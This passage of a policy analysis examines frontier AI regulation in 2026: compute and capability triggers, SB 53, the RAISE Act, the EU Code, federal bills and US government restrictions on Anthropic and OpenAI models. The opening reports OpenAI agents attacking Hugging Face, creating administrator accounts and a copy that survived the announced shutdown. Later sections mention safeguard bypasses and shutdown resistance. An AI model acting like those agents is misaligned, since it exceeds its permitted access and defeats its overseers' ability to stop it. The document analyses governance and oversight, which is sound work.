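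Shutting everything down also took nine days. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, which would have remained after the models were off. A useful law would therefore require a company to know where every copy of a model is running, to practise shutting them all down, and to complete any shutdown within a set time.

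#### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

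Governments may find it easier to agree on the principle of human control than to define it. China's Framework 3.0 already includes the principle that AI should always remain under human control, and few governments would argue for the opposite. "Control" could mean that a person approves each step, that someone can stop the system, or only that a human set the goal. OpenAI arguably met the two looser standards throughout July. Human oversight was also present in June, when its staff looked into an alert about the agents and wrongly let the run continue.

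Disclosure and independent checks would be more useful because they would give others a chance to correct such mistakes, but they would also be harder to negotiate. American and Chinese developers regard their internal models as trade secrets, and their governments increasingly see them as strategic assets. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which leaves Britain without a binding rule on internal use during the talks.

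## How laws and reviews decide which models are covered

Any rule about powerful models, whether for internal use or public release, needs a trigger, which is a test that decides which models the rule covers. Officials spend their time on harmless models if the trigger is too broad and miss dangerous ones if it is too narrow. Legislators and agencies have tried triggers based on the computation used in training, on measured ability in a risk domain, and on ability judged together with safeguards and the form of release.

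### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which places extra duties on its developer. California and most of the federal bills set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. With 15 trillion tokens of data, it gives these results:

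| Parameters | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 billion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those parameters. A very large model can therefore stay below the threshold.

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (a realistic rate for chips sold in 2023), would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in 29. The EU relies on this predictability when it requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

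Compute measures how much computation went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls compute a screen, not a definition of risk, and points out that later training can change what a model can do while using too little compute to take it over the threshold.

For example, in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it had made from its V3 model mainly through reinforcement learning. On a difficult American school mathematics competition, V3 scored 39% and R1 scored 80%. By the rule of thumb, training V3 had taken about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The extra training for R1 took about 5% as much chip time, according to DeepSeek's figures. R1's total was still roughly a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

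Lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting one large training run into two. This rule doesn't help with R1, whose total is still small after adding the 5% for later training. In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

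Training methods also become more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. A fixed threshold would by then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. The Commission can change the EU's threshold. In California, a state department recommends updates each year, but the legislature has to pass them.

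Finally, a training compute total leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. An agent that fails at an attack in one hour can succeed when given fifteen, but its training total stays the same.

### Measured ability

A rule can instead apply to any model that reaches a certain score on a test of a capability such as hacking. Such a rule covers models that a developer trained cheaply or copied from a stronger one, and it covers later improvements if somebody repeats the test. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified cyber benchmark in this way.

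An ability trigger depends on the quality of its tests, and Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating cyber, weapons or loss-of-control abilities. A domain without a test goes uncovered, and a model can escape coverage if the test doesn't bring out its full ability. Developers and hobbyists also publish far too many models for officials to test them all, so in practice officials need an easier first screen, most obviously compute, to choose which ones to test.

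Developers also find it harder to know in advance whether an ability trigger will apply. Before a model is finished, a company can only estimate how it will score, by testing unfinished versions during training and extrapolating from smaller models, and it can't do this if the test is secret. The order does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in July. The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

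De Mooy suggests a compromise borrowed from export control. For decades the American government published the key length above which encryption software needed review but kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keep the test questions classified. That seems right, although a developer can train a model to score just below a published threshold.

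### Ability together with safeguards and release

A third approach is to assess what a model can do, and then what people will actually be able to do with it. Many companies already work this way. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of ability at which a model could be dangerous without extra protections, and the company then decides which protections the model needs.

If a trigger depends on how a model is released, the same model can be covered in one form and not in another. A model that can break into company networks might need no special permission if the developer hosts it, checks customers' identities and filters attacks. Publishing the weights would remove those protections, so a reviewer would treat that release as much more serious. A trigger based only on total compute or a test score would treat both releases the same way.

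The drawback is that somebody has to judge how well the safeguards work. AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, so an optimistic reviewer could easily let a dangerous model through. The judgment also comes late, because developers often settle their safeguards shortly before launch, when the model may already have been in internal use for months.

A developer cannot calculate before training whether officials will accept a release, but it can influence their decision by choosing a narrower one. It could predict the decision fairly well if officials published which combinations of capability and release type they accept. For example, they might allow a model above a certain cyber score to be released to verified customers but not as open weights.

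De Mooy would combine these measures, starting with a simple screen to decide which models officials look at. Tests of dangerous abilities would follow, along with checks for important later training and attention to how widely and in what form the developer will release the model. This is more work than counting operations, but it uses each measure where it is most useful, since compute is a good basis for choosing which developers to examine but not for deciding what to do about them.

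### What California, New York and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it
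- publish a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments, no later than the day it releases the model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger

The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. The law does not require an official to approve the model, so a company can publish its report and release the model on the same day, even if the report describes serious risks.

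Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Trust but Verify*. They describe it as trusting companies to devise the safeguards while giving government the means to check their claims. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in bad policy, but that waiting could leave people exposed. In their view, SB 53 should produce the evidence for better rules. New York and Illinois have followed California's example.

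A law that requires a company to follow its own safety framework is only as strict as that framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Low scores are unsurprising, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods, but a company can evidently comply with SB 53 while promising little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law yet requires safety practices to be adequate, which is a fair description of the American laws.

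New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, and would have forbidden them to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also covered models that these developers distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, which would have narrowed one gap in a compute trigger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and dropped the ban on unsafe releases. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The law takes effect in January 2027.

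The EU goes further by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Most leading companies have signed a Code of Practice that describes how. Signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk in advance, usually bring in outside evaluators, send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market, and promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. They do not need the AI Office to approve the report before launch, but the Commission can restrict a model under separate powers.

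#### How the texts name the harms

The lists of harms are similar, but their differences in wording matter. The New York entries come from the version the legislature passed in June 2025.

| | Weapons | Cyber | Autonomy and control | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | "Expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | A cyberattack by the model with "no meaningful human oversight" | Serious crimes under the same condition, or "evading the control" of developer or user | Not listed |
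| RAISE Act | "Creation or use" of such a weapon | Not listed separately | A crime by the model with "no meaningful human intervention" | Not listed |
| EU Code | "Significantly lowering the barriers" for attackers | "Large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | People unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model | "Strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" |

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 also requires the model to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's threshold for deaths or serious injuries in 2025 was 100 people. A series of attacks that cost $100 million each would not count under SB 53, however many there were.

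California's SB 53 covers a model that helps a person with weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore seems to exclude an attack in which a criminal directs an AI hacking tool at each stage, even if the model does nearly all the skilled work. The EU's wording covers cyberattacks with or without human oversight. California's omission is odd because companies screen customers mainly to stop people from misusing a model.

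SB 53 also covers loss of control narrowly. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July, which may be one reason California's attorney general turned to general law.

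#### Information that is already public

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot). A chatbot that repeats a textbook's account of nerve agents therefore adds no catastrophic risk under the law. The exclusion writes the concept of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing sources, into statute and keeps the rule from applying to ordinary speech about dangerous subjects.

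The exclusion is much less clear when a model gathers its answer from twenty papers. Each fact is public, but the finished method may not exist anywhere in a similar form. A developer could read the exclusion broadly and leave a good deal out of its risk assessment.

The words "other than a foundation model" are probably the most important part, because they prevent a developer from arguing that a rival's model already gives the same answer. Moonshot used that argument to defend the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The drawback is that the law can treat something as a risk even if anyone can download it. This does little harm in a law that mostly requires disclosure, but a licensing law could keep a model off the market for no benefit.

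#### Why only the EU lists manipulation

Harmful manipulation fits least well in a list of severe consequences. The Code limits it to attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Researchers can measure part of this without taking sides, by counting how many people change their minds after talking to a model. But someone still has to decide when influence becomes distortion, which is partly a political judgment.

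American companies may end up using the EU's list anyway, because writing one document that satisfies the longest list takes less work than writing a separate one for each government. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four as in the Code. METR (2025) published a sample framework for developers that draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53.

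### The federal proposals

Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier models by early December 2026, and any still pending when its term ends in January will lapse.

The most developed proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June as a draft for comment, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft resembled the state laws but would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

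On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, sets out its tiers:

- *Frontier developers* have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- *Large developers* also have $50 million in revenue and have spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. They must register, publish a safety framework and have an independent audit each year.
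- *Very large developers* must also retain a federally licensed verification body, which continually assesses whether their safeguards keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the last duty and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation under California's SB 53. The verification body would judge whether safeguards are good enough, which SB 53 does not require anyone to do. The bill also includes an emergency power, but developers would not ordinarily need permission to release a model.

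The tiers depend on a company's revenue as well as compute, which spares small companies heavier duties they may not be able to afford. But revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A well-funded start-up with almost no revenue could spend $3 billion on a model and owe only the lightest duties.

Senators have considered stronger measures. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators in September wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Semafor later described a bill being prepared by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If the bill stays that narrow, it will leave out cyberattacks, which have prompted most of what the government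 has done.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, comes closer to licensing. According to LegisLetter's summary, it would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers would have to comply with the programme before deploying such a model.

#### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper that circulated in November, proposes a graded scale instead of a single threshold. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define and publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each level. The scale is patterned on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety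 levels for laboratories.

A scale has an advantage over a single threshold because officials can treat a model slightly above the line differently from one far above it. But biosafety levels are harder to adapt to AI than the paper suggests. A biosafety level applies to work with a known organism in a particular room. Officials would have to revise an AI model's level after release, because the model can become more dangerous when a customer connects it to new tools.

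Federal examiners would also work inside the most advanced companies, with full access to models and facilities, and review safeguards while the companies build their models. They would not review content moderation or business decisions. Resident examiners could have looked into the warnings that OpenAI received before July.

The precedent is bank supervision, which is only partly encouraging. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Access does not help much if examiners can't require fixes, and the paper does not specify whether they could halt a release.

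#### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban and a new Cabinet department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported. Advanced development would pause until the regulator had working rules and a review process. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the forbidden systems in two ways:

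- systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so
- systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the ban also covers programs able to subvert commands to shut down.

This trigger depends only on what a model can do, and its first part is very broad. Today's best models already match skilled people in mathematics, programming and much scientific calculation, so a court could reasonably find that the ban covers products on sale now. The phrase "easily be modified" makes coverage even harder to predict, because a developer would have to know what other people might add to its model. The second part is closer to the harm that worries the sponsors, but no safe test could show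 that a system is able to overthrow a government. The ability to resist shutdown is more practical to test, since testers can give a model a shutdown command in a closed environment and watch what it does.

### One imagined model

Suppose a small company trains a model with 60 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and plans to publish the weights. The model can take over a well-defended corporate network without help, but it answers biology questions poorly.

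| Rule or proposal | Does it cover the model? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | No | Below 10²⁶ operations |
| EU AI Act | Not automatically | Below 10²⁵, though the Commission can designate it |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Below 10²⁶ |
| Executive Order 14409 | Probably | Strong cyber ability, but taking part is voluntary |
| Proposed hazard levels | Probably | High cyber hazard, but the company might have no resident examiner |
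| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Possibly | A skilled hacker may be able to subvert shutdown |
| Ability judged with safeguards and release | Yes | Strong cyber ability in open weights |

The rules that bind developers mostly do not cover this model, and the existing arrangement that would cover it is voluntary. The 2025 version of New York's act would not have covered it either, even if the company had distilled it from a frontier model. Training costs about $10 million, assuming $2 an hour for each chip and the chip speed used earlier. That is twice the act's threshold for distilled models but far below the $100 million at which the company would have counted as a large developer.

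The EU could designate the model based on its test results or number of business users, but someone would first have to bring it to the Commission's attention. By the time a model has many users, people have already downloaded its weights.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think tank's proposal for compulsory review, defines frontier models "by training volume and capability". If a model has to meet both conditions, a small model with a dangerous ability would not be covered. If either is enough, that model would be covered, but so would many large, harmless ones. A sensible version would use compute to find most candidates and let officials add a smaller model when there is evidence of a dangerous ability.

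If the company hosted the model for vetted security firms instead of publishing the weights, only the last row of the table would clearly change. The model's compute total and hacking score would be the same in both cases, which is a good argument for judging how a model is released as well as what it can do.

### Abilities that fall between the lists

Listing risks separately encourages testing for them separately, which can miss dangers that require two abilities at once. Someone who wants dangerous DNA has to get past the supplier's screening as well as do the laboratory work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives a group a 20% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and that screening stops 95% of illicit orders. The group's overall chance of success is 1%. If the model can also hack a trusted customer's account to place the orders, and screening then stops only half of them,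 the chance rises to 10%.

A biology tester would probably assume that screening works as usual, and a cyber tester might see only a modest ability to take over accounts. Each could correctly report that the model was below the threshold in their own domain.

Nobody can test every way that risks from different domains might combine. Four domains already produce eleven combinations of two or more, and each could involve many different plots. It would be more practical to start from the defences people rely on, such as DNA screening or chemical suppliers' identity checks, and ask whether any of the model's abilities would defeat them. The EU Code allows this approach, because signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four it names.

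Another gap, according to De Mooy, is that danger can come from several models working together. One model might find a flaw, another write the exploit and a third choose the targets, although none of them would alarm a tester on its own. She would extend review to the whole system, including its tools and data, and hold whoever assembles it accountable as well as whoever trained the models. SB 53 only partly addresses this, because it excludes harm from a model combined with other software unless the model contributed materially. When several models are involved, each developer could blame the others.

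However, a rule for combined abilities would give officials more discretion. If they could hold back any model that might contribute to some harm together with something else, they could hold back almost every model. They should have to describe and demonstrate the combination, just as they would a single ability.

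## Voluntary review and government permission in the United States in 2026

Executive Order 14409 is the only existing US arrangement that would probably cover a small model with strong hacking abilities. Companies take part voluntarily, but how voluntary this is depends on what would happen to a company that refused.

In a voluntary review, a company can refuse to show officials a model, or ignore their advice, and release the model without penalty. Under licensing, the company cannot lawfully release the model until officials permit it. Informal pressure lies between the two, because the company may lawfully refuse, but officials can make refusal damaging to the company, for instance by withholding contracts or using some other legal power against it.

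Voluntary review and government permission can look identical from outside, because in both cases the company hands over a model, officials test it, and the company then releases it. Only a refusal would clearly show whether the review was voluntary, and a company that expects to be punished for refusing will rarely refuse. Outsiders therefore have to judge from what officials did to other companies, who chose the release date, and whether anyone spoke of approval.

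### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, were to lead the work. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, was only one of the bodies they had to consult.

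After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides when a model's result on the classified benchmark makes it a covered frontier model. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities.

The framework lets a developer do three things:

- ask officials whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early

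Many accounts place the 30 days of government access just before public release, including the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026). The order places them before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which usually happens earlier. If partners get a model nine weeks before the public, roughly the head start Anthropic gave defenders in the spring, the government's access could begin 93 days before public release. Officials would then see a less finished model but have much more time to act on what they found.

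The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create such a system lawfully. The clause limits only what officials may create under that section. Another part of the order preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

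The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order. The Congressional Research Service warned that developers may decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that a federal store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

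On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a written order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws.

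On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. This order makes some sense if officials worried mainly about who could use the model, since they could check a short list of cyber defenders but not the general public. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Glasswing's foreign partners and some of its American ones were still waiting for Mythos 5.

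#### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, has given the fullest version of the government's case. In his account, as Rozenshtein relays it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks considered the failure serious and said it made a cyber weapon operable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. When Anthropic refused, officials reluctantly turned to export controls.

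Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening. The company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which exposed minor flaws that were already known. It added that the US government, AISI and others had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities.

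Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. The report that alarmed officials came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and its cloud supplier. Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

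Anthropic's account has more support on marginal risk. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. Anthropic also says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the comparison with other models comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose. It shows that the researchers got ordinary results from Fable 5, but not what a more persistent attacker might have got.

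The two sides also differ over Anthropic's conduct. Neither of the company's posts mentions the request that Sacks says it refused. If officials did make that request and Anthropic refused, they had better grounds for acting than those stated in the letter. Even then, a remedy aimed at foreigners fitted the problem badly, because a faulty safeguard is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The letter singled out foreigners presumably because export law is about foreigners.

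Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If other models offer the same help, the filter makes Fable 5 less convenient for its users without keeping that help from attackers.

#### Was it retaliation?

In February, during a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using the company's chatbot and wrote that his administration would not do business with it again. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also tried to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which AM 920 The Answer's *White House chief of staff meets with Anthropic CEO* called unprecedented. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court when the Commerce letter arrived in June. Hegseth celebrated the export controls, writing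 that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out.

Some facts suggest otherwise. The warning came from Amazon, which had strong reasons to want Anthropic to succeed. Officials lifted the controls in under three weeks, and during that time they also asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, to restrict a model. Even the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, one of the harshest critiques of the episode, acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

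Retaliation therefore remains unproved. But the government's letter gave no specifics, which left people to judge the decision by the earlier quarrel. The government could have answered the charge by stating what it had found and why Fable 5 was worse than rival models.

#### The terms of return

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic says the commitments include earlier government access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. It also promised to give officials its reports on malicious users before publishing them.

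Most of these are reasonable steps for a developer, and Anthropic had been taking some of them for nearly two years. But it listed them on the day it got its best product back, so they are poor evidence of what companies would offer voluntarily. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

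While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

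OpenAI complied on 26 June, giving about 20 customers access to the model. The Associated Press reported that only customers the administration had approved could use it. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes this more mildly, stating that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Approval would let officials veto individual customers, which sharing a list alone would not.

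OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI assessed the model as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

The Commerce Department approved a wider release after more testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, which relayed a report by Axios. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the broad launch on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

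OpenAI's 13-day delay fits informal pressure much better than voluntary review. OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, and there was talk of approval, which a company free to launch would not need. Still, OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). No public order required the delay, and a company might well accept a wait of that length to stay on good terms with officials who were still writing the rules.

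### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. A White House official said that even if documents are not classified, the government can decide against "broadcast[ing] them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, staff presented the framework to a group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details.

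People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed-weight models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The latter could include biological weapons as well as hacking, which would go beyond the order's benchmark. Several officials from different parts of the administration conduct the review, and no single office is in charge.

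During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it. These limits may be among the more useful provisions, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI before any release. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Staff may have used a model internally for months by then, so the limits would apply only to the last part of the risky period.

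#### Leaving out open weights

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Leaving them unrestricted after release is realistic, but the exclusion omits the form of release for which review before publication matters most.

The exclusion has a practical reason, since Moonshot and the other leading open-weight developers are Chinese and would not have submitted their models to the NSA. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted the large overlap between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. The article also reported experts' fears that the framework could give Chinese competitors an edge.

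Some American open-weight developers did not welcome being left out of the voluntary review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports their concern that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* later reported that the administration was considering extending the review to open models. This would bring the riskiest form of release under review, but only for companies willing to take part.

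### The autumn releases and the Joint Commitment

OpenAI imposed the next delay itself, announcing on 7 August that it would hold Astra back until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

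In this case the company found the danger, chose the remedy and then told the government. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will hold back a model without being ordered to. However, the decision came less than a month after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, when a hasty launch would have looked especially bad. Other developers may not do the same. In February, Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful company stopped while others carried on.

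Much less is known about how the US government reviewed the autumn models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone on 1 September and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Astra followed two days later, and Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The public record does not establish whether the NSA called any of these a covered model, how long officials had each one, or what they concluded.

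There are some indirect signs of review. Anthropic had promised in June to give officials early access, and in September the White House reportedly knew enough about coming models to ask that British testers wait for them. Fable 5.1 came out 28 days after the meeting on the framework, so any review that began after the meeting was shorter than the 30-day maximum. The best-documented government test of an autumn model before its launch is AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in Britain.

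At the end of September, after a meeting with Trump, the heads of leading AI companies agreed on the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies undertook to:

- monitor the abilities and alignment of their models (alignment means, roughly, whether a model pursues what its developer intends)
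- give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems
- bring in outside evaluators
- have an independent committee of the board review reports on these controls

The agreement puts more weight on how companies govern themselves than the promises of 2023 did, and the board committee could matter if its members are willing to overrule a chief executive. But the White House announced no means of enforcement, even though three months earlier the administration had judged one of the companies' models dangerous enough to take off the market. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", praised the companies' "self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models.

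The framework remained unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. By November, CAISI also had closer ties to the White House, which brought its testers closer to the people who had requested the summer's restrictions.

### Was this licensing?

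The answer differs from one event to the next.

| Event | Could the company lawfully refuse? | Who decided when access would widen? | Closest description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter of 12 June to Anthropic | Not without challenging it | The government | Licensing, for two models |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Apparently | OpenAI, reportedly after Commerce approved | Informal pressure |
| August framework | Yes, on paper | Unknown | Voluntary review with pressure behind it |
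| Delay of Astra | It was OpenAI's own decision | OpenAI | Company decision |
| Joint Commitment | Yes | The companies | Voluntary promise |

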